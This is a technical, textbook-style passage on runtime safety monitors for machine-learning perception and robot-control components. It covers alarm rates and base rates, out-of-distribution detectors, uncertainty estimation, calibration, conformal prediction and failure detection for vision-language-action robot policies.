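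Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but an engineer can't use it to determine where to set the threshold or how many alarms to expect.

The number of alarms depends heavily on how common errors are. Take 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor that catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the rest. It catches 90 errors and lets 10 through. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so it raises 585 alarms, of which only 90 are real. If errors become ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, the proportion of real alarms collapses:

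| | 100 errors in 10,000 | 10 errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | under 2% |

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The monitor's two rates and its AUROC are the same in both columns. With a better network, fewer errors get through, but each alarm is also less likely to be real. For half the alarms in the second column to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A camera that produces ten outputs a second reaches 10,000 in under 17 minutes, so even the first column would mean an alarm every 1.7 seconds on average. The alarms would tend to cluster, though, because successive pictures are so similar.

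Dario and colleagues measured this trade-off on their runway network. They combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the general appearance of the picture and the network's internal values. Together the monitors rejected about half of the pictures that the network got wrong. They also rejected pictures that it got right, and these false alarms made up 31% of the test set. Fewer than one rejection in four was justified, even though errors were very common. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many pictures for use in safety-critical systems. The figures also depend on the IoU threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, some of the errors that the monitors caught would have counted as false alarms.

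### Counting the harm of needless interventions

Rates that count all errors equally can make a monitor look much better than it is. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that can account for the consequences of errors. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety, residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with perfect perception, and availability cost is how much progress the system loses because the monitor intervenes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how researchers estimate such quantities in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

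Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a simulation where a car has to brake when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car when the picture lost contrast or when detected objects appeared too suddenly. It caught about three-quarters of the errors in individual pictures and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all pictures. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents and cut the time spent driving by 80%. A single false alarm was enough to end a run because the car did not start again after stopping. The simulation also assumed that the car could stop instantly, and its safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, not the risk of the car being hit from behind.

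A needless intervention can also be dangerous. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rejects places that seem to contain a road or a building. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe places. But it raised the average safety score of the place where the drone would come down by only 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on some pictures it made matters worse by rejecting a good place.

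*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when an error is hazardous. In its tests, an error was hazardous if a missed object would lead to a collision. False alarms and phantom objects can also be hazardous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds.

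An engineer can decide whether a monitor is worth having by comparing H, the average harm from a wrong output that gets through, with h, the average harm from a needless intervention. If a justified alarm always prevents the harm, the monitor in the example with 100 errors is worth having when 90H is greater than 495h, so an uncaught error must be more than 5.5 times as harmful as a needless intervention. With 10 errors, it must be about 55 times as harmful. A needless stop in an empty car park might easily do little enough harm to meet that condition, but hard braking on a motorway might not.

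Uber made this kind of judgement when it set its software to wait one second before braking. After the crash, it removed the delay and let the software brake hard even when that could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

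## Inputs the component was not prepared for

An engineer can check a component's input even when nobody can check its output against the truth. If all the training and test pictures of runways show clear days, they provide no evidence about how the component performs in snow, so it may seem sensible to reject any picture with snow in it. A monitor that does this needs a definition of the inputs the component is prepared for. Engineers use three such definitions and often confuse them.

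### Three boundaries

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Dario and colleagues defined one for their runway detector. It requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear weather, daylight, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends 3 nautical miles out and limits the aircraft's angles, for example roll to 10 degrees.

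An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data. Statisticians treat the training inputs as random draws from a distribution, and an OOD input as a draw from a different one.

An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the component gets it wrong. The term comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who define the scope of a network f as

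D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. The ODD belongs to the system and the distribution to the training data, but the scope belongs to one particular network. Retraining the network changes its scope even if the ODD and the data stay the same.

Dario and colleagues draw the ODD as a large region with two smaller ones inside it, the training distribution and the model scope, which partly overlap. A picture of a runway can then fall in any of five places:

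| Region | Example of a runway picture |
|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | The aircraft is banking at 20 degrees |
| Inside the ODD, familiar, read correctly | An ordinary approach on a clear day, with the box tightly around the runway |
| Inside the ODD, familiar, misread | A similar approach on an equally clear day, but the box is too wide and its IoU is only 0.6 |
| Inside the ODD, unfamiliar, read correctly | Low sun makes the picture brighter than any in training, but the box is right |
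| Inside the ODD, unfamiliar, misread | A camera fault covers the picture in speckles, and the network finds no runway |

Guérin and colleagues show that a network can misclassify a familiar kind of input and correctly classify an unfamiliar one. Their network, tested on small photographs of animals and vehicles, mistook an ordinary picture of a frog for a ship but still recognised a cat in a picture they had brightened by a factor of four.

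Real data are less tidy than the drawing. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 pictures in the runway training set (64%) met the ODD's limits on position and angle, and Dario and colleagues had to discard the rest. The edge of the training distribution is also vague. In the experiment with brightened photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a brightening factor of two, 55% at three and 38% at four, and no point in that decline marks where the pictures became out of distribution.

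### How the detectors work

Researchers developed most OOD detectors for classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes. A classifier reduces the picture to a list of numbers h, called features. Near its end, it uses these features to compute one score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function then converts the logits into shares that sum to one, just as the runway network of Valentin and colleagues converts its patch scores.

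The simplest detector treats a classifier's largest softmax output as its confidence and rejects the input if that value is too low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this method for catching both errors and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that softmax outputs are misleading if read as probabilities of being right. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported that the method was still hard to beat.

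Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the shares unchanged. Logits of 12 and 2 give the same shares as logits of 5 and −5. The energy score retains the difference:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is about −12 for the first pair and −5 for the second, and lower energy suggests a more familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a familiar and an unfamiliar picture had largest shares of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. One weakness is that a trained classifier may produce larger logits for some classes whatever the input, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit first. *CORE* (2026) points out a more serious problem: any detector based only on logits will miss an unfamiliar input that happens to produce confident logits.

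Other detectors use the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features usually vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes a gap count for less in a feature that usually varies more. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated one by 10, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first and 0.25 in the second.

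A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training pictures and measures the distance from a new picture's features to the k-th closest stored set. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses a k of five in its version for an object detector. *CORE* found that feature-based detectors are more sensitive than logit-based ones to the type of network they are attached to.

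The box method records the smallest and largest value that each neuron in a layer takes on the training pictures. If one neuron ranged from 0 to 3 and another from 1 to 5, a new picture with values of 2 and 6 lies outside the box. A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so engineers usually sort the training pictures into clusters, draw a box around each, and reject any new picture that lies outside all of them. Guérin and colleagues found it better to leave out training pictures that the network misreads. In one case, only 127 of 50,000 pictures were misread, but they stretched the boxes considerably. Across all tests, leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were real stayed at 68%.

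An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It is trained only on familiar pictures, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less well. The detector therefore uses the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original picture and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The detector misses an unfamiliar picture if the autoencoder rebuilds it well.

| Detector | Needs from the component | Needs from the training data |
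|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Final shares | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Class averages and covariance |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | Stored features of the pictures |
| Boxes | Values of the neurons in one layer | Their ranges in each cluster |
| Autoencoder | Nothing | The pictures themselves |

All of these except the boxes also need a threshold. Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for those that examine only the input, which in this table is just the autoencoder. They class the other five as OMS monitors because unusual values inside the network may come from an unusual picture or from the network's error on an ordinary one.

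### The argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The reasoning behind OOD monitoring runs as follows:

1. A monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs.
2. The component is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.
3. The component is reliable on familiar inputs.
4. Using an unreliable output is worse than falling back.

Therefore the system should reject unfamiliar inputs and accept the rest. Engineers often leave the claim about familiar inputs unstated, but without it there would be no reason to accept any input. Whether falling back is better depends on how much harm needless interventions do, as in the previous section. Experiments can test the other three claims.

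Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar inputs, combined with eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 655 ImageNet photographs that belong to none of these classes but that the original annotators had put in one anyway. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. With each threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the best combination still accepted 64% of the unfamiliar ones. The test is unusually hard because people had made the same mistakes. For one of the classifiers, the best detector wrongly accepted 3.8 times as many pictures as on NINCO, an earlier test set.

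Guérin and colleagues simulated a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar picture and no others, to see what would follow from perfect recognition. They could do this because they knew which set each picture came from. They used three collections of small images: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with 10 and 100 classes of objects, and SVHN, with house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. They tested two networks for each collection, which made 54 scenarios.

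In scenarios where the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the network could not classify them correctly. The perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of these scenarios, because the network also misclassified some familiar pictures. With altered pictures and attacks, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

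The percentage of errors that an OOD monitor misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network misreads 7% of familiar pictures and all unfamiliar ones. If half of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD monitor catches 5,000 errors and misses 350, or 6.5%. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it catches 100 errors and misses 693, or 87%. Even a perfect OOD monitor could therefore miss most of the errors in a system that mostly stays within familiar conditions.

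Zimmermann and colleagues measured something similar for people in photographs. Their detector, YOLOv8, found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test pictures. They then added monitors that rejected suspicious pictures, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. With a nearest-neighbour monitor, YOLOv8 still found only 65.1% of the people in the accepted pictures. They also trained a monitor on examples of people that YOLOv8 had missed, using a second, general-purpose vision network for comparison. This raised the figure to 84.5%. But on unfamiliar pictures such as cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather, the figure was 34.2% with the trained monitor, just 1.4 percentage points higher than with the nearest-neighbour monitor.

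The link between unfamiliarity and failure is also weak for robots. In one set of tests in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five out-of-distribution (OOD) scores predicted task failure with a balanced accuracy between 0.54 and 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

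An engineer setting a monitor's threshold often has no examples of the inputs it should catch, because nobody foresaw them. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They used the same three image collections and nine kinds of threat as Guérin and colleagues, and tested four detectors (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and boxes) on two networks per collection. This gave 24 monitors and 216 combinations of monitor and threat.

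For each combination they tuned the threshold on four sets of pictures: ordinary pictures alone, ordinary pictures plus the threat used in the final test, ordinary pictures plus the eight other threats, and ordinary pictures plus all nine. One of their tuning targets was the g-mean:

g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

This measure falls to zero if a monitor rejects or accepts everything. The common F1 score, used earlier, does not count correctly accepted outputs, and in 116 of 864 runs it led to a threshold that rejected every picture.

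Thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues tuned them on the actual threat. Adding eight unrelated threats to the tuning set instead worked less well, and including the actual threat alongside those eight made no significant difference. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary pictures alone and maximising the g-mean worked better than adding unrelated threats. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of threats, from imperceptible changes to drastic ones, spreads the scores too widely to give a useful threshold. Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which method tends to perform better but not by how much. The result still casts doubt on published evaluations that tune a monitor on the same kind of threat they test it on.

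It might seem possible to correct the threshold later, using the scores that the monitor records in operation. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on doing this without knowing which inputs were really unfamiliar. Imagine two situations that produce exactly the same scores. In one, every input is legitimate, but conditions have changed and more of them score highly. In the other, a share π of the inputs is unfamiliar and accounts for the extra high scores. Any automatic procedure must choose the same threshold in both. If it has to keep the false-alarm rate at α in the first situation, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it can guarantee to catch in the second is at most

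κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 5% and π at 10%, κ is about 34%. This is a worst case, and unfamiliar inputs with more distinctive scores would be easier to catch.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on the same task. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's recorded position and angles against the approach cone. The OOD monitor calculated each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the network's internal values for correctly detected runways.

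On the ordinary test set, the combination caught about half of the errors at the price of many false alarms, as the previous section described. The separate results are more revealing. Converted into rates, they are:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would have the same rate in both columns. The ODD and OOD monitors come close to that, and only the OMS monitor clearly picked out errors. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But three monitors that each rejected as many pictures as the real ones, chosen at random, would also overlap little. Together they would have rejected just over 42% of the pictures, compared with 41% for the real monitors.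 The OOD monitor may have raised so many false alarms because the training pictures covered only 22 runways, while the test pictures showed 79 others.

A second experiment used damaged versions of the same pictures. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths, which made 15 sets of 2,212 pictures. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. Four of the sets illustrate the range of results:

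| Damage | Network wrong | OOD monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected | OMS monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor responded to how a picture looked, whether or not the network could cope with it. It rejected nearly all the noisy pictures, which was very useful when the noise was heavy and the network usually failed, but when the noise was slight, the network was still right about two pictures in three. The monitor let most of the blurred pictures through, although the network was wrong more often on them than on the foggy ones. The OMS monitor did worst on heavy noise, probably because it examines only the runways that the network has marked and so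 has nothing to examine when the network finds none.

Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's strictness as a precaution, since such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, and the argument is stronger for fog. The ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor cannot check for it because the dataset contains no weather records. When the OOD monitor rejects foggy pictures, it enforces a condition the designers set, even if the network could have read those pictures correctly.

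### Whether detection can be learned at all

Mathematicians have asked whether better detectors could remove these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if some algorithm A, given n familiar examples S, produces detectors that approach the best possible error rate as n grows:

E[R(A(S))] − min_h R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

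R is the error rate, and the minimum is over all detectors h under consideration. The bound must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that might occur, although the algorithm gets examples only of the familiar ones.

Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general when they can overlap with familiar ones, and sometimes even when they cannot. They concluded that no one should expect a detector that works everywhere. They also found conditions that make detection learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

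Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition so that the number of examples needed no longer has a limit fixed in advance. Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries. Detection becomes possible if there is a gap, meaning that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour method with τ as its threshold. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri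 prove similar results when there is no gap but the probabilities vary smoothly.

Some unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture from a camera with its lens cap on, are probably separated from the training pictures by a gap. Haze, dusk and worn paint develop gradually from conditions that the training pictures cover, so no gap separates them from familiar inputs.

### Do the detectors measure the right thing?

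Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Logit-based detectors measure how uncertain a network is about which known class to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A network learns only the features that help it distinguish its own classes, and these may be useless for recognising anything else.

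Detectors that rely on a network's features can miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of a familiar class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty can also be high for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable, and logit-based detectors separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

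Modelling the familiar inputs directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are numbers drawn from normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns the same low probability to 2 and −2. Yet 2 is about seven times more likely under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar one. Correctly classifying an input depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the training data provide only the familiar one.

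Larger networks reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, an advantage that no real detector would have. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard ImageNet test. The objection also applies to combining several networks, because their disagreement is still about which known class to choose.

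One defence of these detectors is that they can be trained with unfamiliar examples. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, with ideal training, the energy score becomes a linear function of the probability that an input is familiar. The score then measures what Li and colleagues ask for, but only relative to the unfamiliar examples in the training set. Li and colleagues tested how well such training generalises by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but had trouble with hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

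Garov and Chaudhuri instead defend detectors on the grounds that they work reasonably well on many benchmarks. They suggest that real data may have favourable properties, such as gaps, that the pessimistic theorems do not assume. That is plausible for inputs of an entirely different kind, but the ImageNet photographs that human annotators mislabelled are a clear counterexample for closely related inputs.

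Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can be defended as a precaution even if detectors do not predict errors. If engineers have tested a runway network only in clear weather, its error rate in fog is unknown, and that alone may be a good reason to reject foggy pictures. A monitor can enforce such a limit if engineers can name and measure the condition. The limit does not help with errors on familiar inputs, which an OOD monitor is designed to accept.

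## How unsure the component is

A component can also be wrong on familiar inputs, and one clue to these errors is how uncertain each output is. Uncertainty about an output is the spread of answers that could still be right, given the input and what the component has learned, whereas unfamiliarity is a property of the input alone. A familiar input can still have an uncertain output. If the training set contains many distant runways, a picture taken from several kilometres away is familiar, but the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, so each corner could lie in several places. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar input, as when one trained without any pictures of dogs labels a dog a cat.

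### Noise and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from noise in the data and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, relate both to a network's error rate in operation:

G = Σ_x [N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here N(x) is the network's output for input x, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in operation. The bracket equals 1 if the output is wrong and 0 otherwise.

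A network's error rate, G, has three parts. Suppose a network is wrong on 8% of inputs. With the best possible weights, the same design would be wrong on 5%, and the best classifier of any design would be wrong on 2%. The gap between 8% and 5% is the estimation error, which better training or more data can reduce. The gap between 5% and 2% is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of design. Both are epistemic. The remaining 2% is the Bayes error, which is aleatoric. It can arise when one person labels a picture "cyclist" and another labels the same picture "pedestrian". Better data, such as pictures from a sharper camera, can remove this error, but training cannot.

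A network can learn to estimate noise because the training set contains many distant runways, and the errors on them have a typical size. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to measure because it comes from cases missing from the training set, so the network has no such examples to learn from.

### Calibration

Many components output a confidence along with each answer. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right:

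P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c

If a network makes 1,000 runway detections, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right, it is calibrated at that confidence level. If only 750 are right, it is overconfident, and an engineer who planned for 100 errors will get 250.

A common correction is to divide all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax, with T chosen so that the confidences fit a separate set of labelled pictures. For example, with two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the first class is 98%. With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0 and the confidence falls to 88%, but the network still chooses the same class.

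A confidence score can be well calibrated and still fail to detect errors. A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on that confidence can separate its errors from its correct answers, so the confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks should agree when the data determine the answer, but may disagree when they don't. The monitor uses this disagreement as its uncertainty score.

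Suppose five networks place a runway corner at 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 pixels from the left edge of one picture, and at 80, 95, 101, 109 and 120 pixels in another. The average is 101 both times, but the variance is 2 for the first picture and about 180 for the second. If each network m outputs its own estimate of the noise, σ_m², as well as a position μ_m, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

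With a noise variance of 1, the totals are 3 and about 181. A monitor might accept the first position and reject the second.

The members can also be confidently wrong together, because they share their training data, labels and usually their design. If every pedestrian in the training pictures is on a marked crossing, all five networks may learn to rely on the crossing and miss a person elsewhere. In numbers, let each network's error be a shared part b plus an individual part with variance v. The squared error of the average of M networks is then about b² + v/M, but their disagreement reflects only v. If b is 10 pixels and v is 1, the networks differ by about a pixel while all of them are about ten pixels off. Adding more networks does not help. (How far separate safeguards can fail independently is a question for a later section.)

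Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured what an ensemble added in one robot simulation. Five small networks predicted each movement of a robot arm, and the score compared the prediction with what the arm did:

z² = average over coordinates of (actual − predicted)² / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

The score gives a surprising movement less weight if the ensemble expected noise or its members disagreed. Adding this score to a predictor of task failure that already used the task, the elapsed time and the arm's motion raised the AUROC by 0.0099, about half of the 0.02 set beforehand as a worthwhile gain. The ensemble's advantage over a simple linear model trained on the same data was only 0.0018, which is within the margin of error.

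### Conformal prediction

Neither a calibrated confidence nor an ensemble score comes with a guarantee for new cases. Conformal prediction provides one, and it works with any network, however poor. For the runway camera, it has four steps:

1. Engineers collect n labelled pictures that they did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each case a score that measures how wrong the network was, such as the distance in pixels between the predicted and the true corner.
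3. They choose an error allowance α, sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, the system draws a circle of radius q around each predicted corner.

The guarantee is that the new case's score, which nobody can observe, will probably be no larger than the threshold:

P(s_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3.1 pixels, the true corner lies within 3.1 pixels of the predicted one with at least 90% probability.

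The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. In a ranking of all 100 scores without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any place. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of exceeding it is 10%. The argument does not depend on how the network works, although a poor network gets a larger circle.

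For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax probability of the true class. The system then outputs every class whose score is at or below the threshold, for example "pedestrian or cyclist". A monitor can reject an output that contains too many classes.

Smaller allowances need more labelled cases. An allowance of 1% needs at least 99, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score. An allowance of one in a million needs at least 999,999. With fewer cases than the minimum, the formula gives a rank higher than n, and only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee.

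### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over the cases that might come up, and the probability for a particular picture may be very different. Suppose 90% of approaches are in clear air and 10% in haze. A threshold could cover the true corner in 98% of the clear pictures and only 18% of the hazy ones, and the average would still be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The overall figure would badly mislead a pilot in haze. Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, but only for conditions they have thought of and have enough data on.

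The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the coverage of a particular threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An engineer who happened to draw easy pictures may have set a threshold that is permanently too low.

If conditions drift after calibration, new pictures are no longer exchangeable with the calibration pictures. If a share ε of new pictures comes from changed conditions, and in the worst case the threshold covers none of them, the guaranteed coverage drops to (1 − ε)(1 − α). With ε at 20% and α at 10%, the guaranteed coverage is 72%. Recalibrating would restore the guarantee, but it requires true answers for pictures from the new conditions, which a runway camera in service does not have.

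A robot's own actions can break exchangeability even when its surroundings stay the same. If a taxiing aircraft misjudges its position and steers slightly off course, the next picture shows the runway from a less common angle, which makes another error more likely. Successive pictures therefore can't be treated as cases in random order. Engineers can get around this by treating a whole run as one case and using its worst score, provided that new runs are produced the same way as the calibration runs. Retraining the robot's controller changes the situations it gets into, so the old calibration no longer applies. The calibration also doesn't apply to the rest of a run after an intervention if the calibration runs had no interventions.

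### Forecasting a safety violation

A wrong output often takes time to cause harm, so some monitors predict where the system is heading. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. Their safety metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5

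which becomes zero or positive when the aircraft breaks the requirement. A forecasting network receives recent values of y, the recent outputs of the camera network and facts such as the angle of the sun. It predicts a range of future values, and the monitor uses the unfavourable end of that range. At 4 metres from the centreline, y is −1. If the middle forecast is −0.4 but the pessimistic one is +0.3, the monitor raises an alarm.

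This approach ignores harmless errors. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. They compared four types of forecasting network on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car. The best one, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, was most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react. The monitor needs past values of the safety metric, which for the aircraft come from satellite positioning. Few systems have a comparable measurement of their distance to every pedestrian.

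### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Research since 2025 has concentrated on robot arms driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup upright", and outputs the arm's movements. The detectors in this research predict whether the current attempt at the task, called a run, will fail.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) feed the VLA model's last-layer features into a small second network, which outputs a failure score at every step. They trained this network on successful and failed runs from several tasks, labelling each run only by its outcome. In simulation, they used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks with 50 runs each, and trained on 60% of the runs from seven tasks. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing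 a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three tasks for testing.

The alarm threshold, which varies over time, comes from conformal prediction on successful runs. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a fraction α of successful runs will ever cross the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm declares a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. If a robot fails in 10% of runs, and a detector catches 80% of those failures but also flags 10% of successful runs (α = 10%), only 47% of its alarms are real.

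Confidence taken directly from the VLA model predicted failure poorly. Gu and colleagues tried four measures based on the model's output probabilities, which had average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on new simulated tasks. Sampling several actions and measuring how much they vary worked better, but drawing ten samples slowed one model by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement with less computation. A VLA model typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Their detector raises an alarm if the overlapping parts keep disagreeing or if the features are far from those of the training data. It needs no failed runs and adds at most 3 milliseconds per plan. On six real tasks with two VLA models, the area under its precision-recall curve ranged from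 0.63 to 1.00 (1.00 means that some threshold caught every failure without a false alarm). Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

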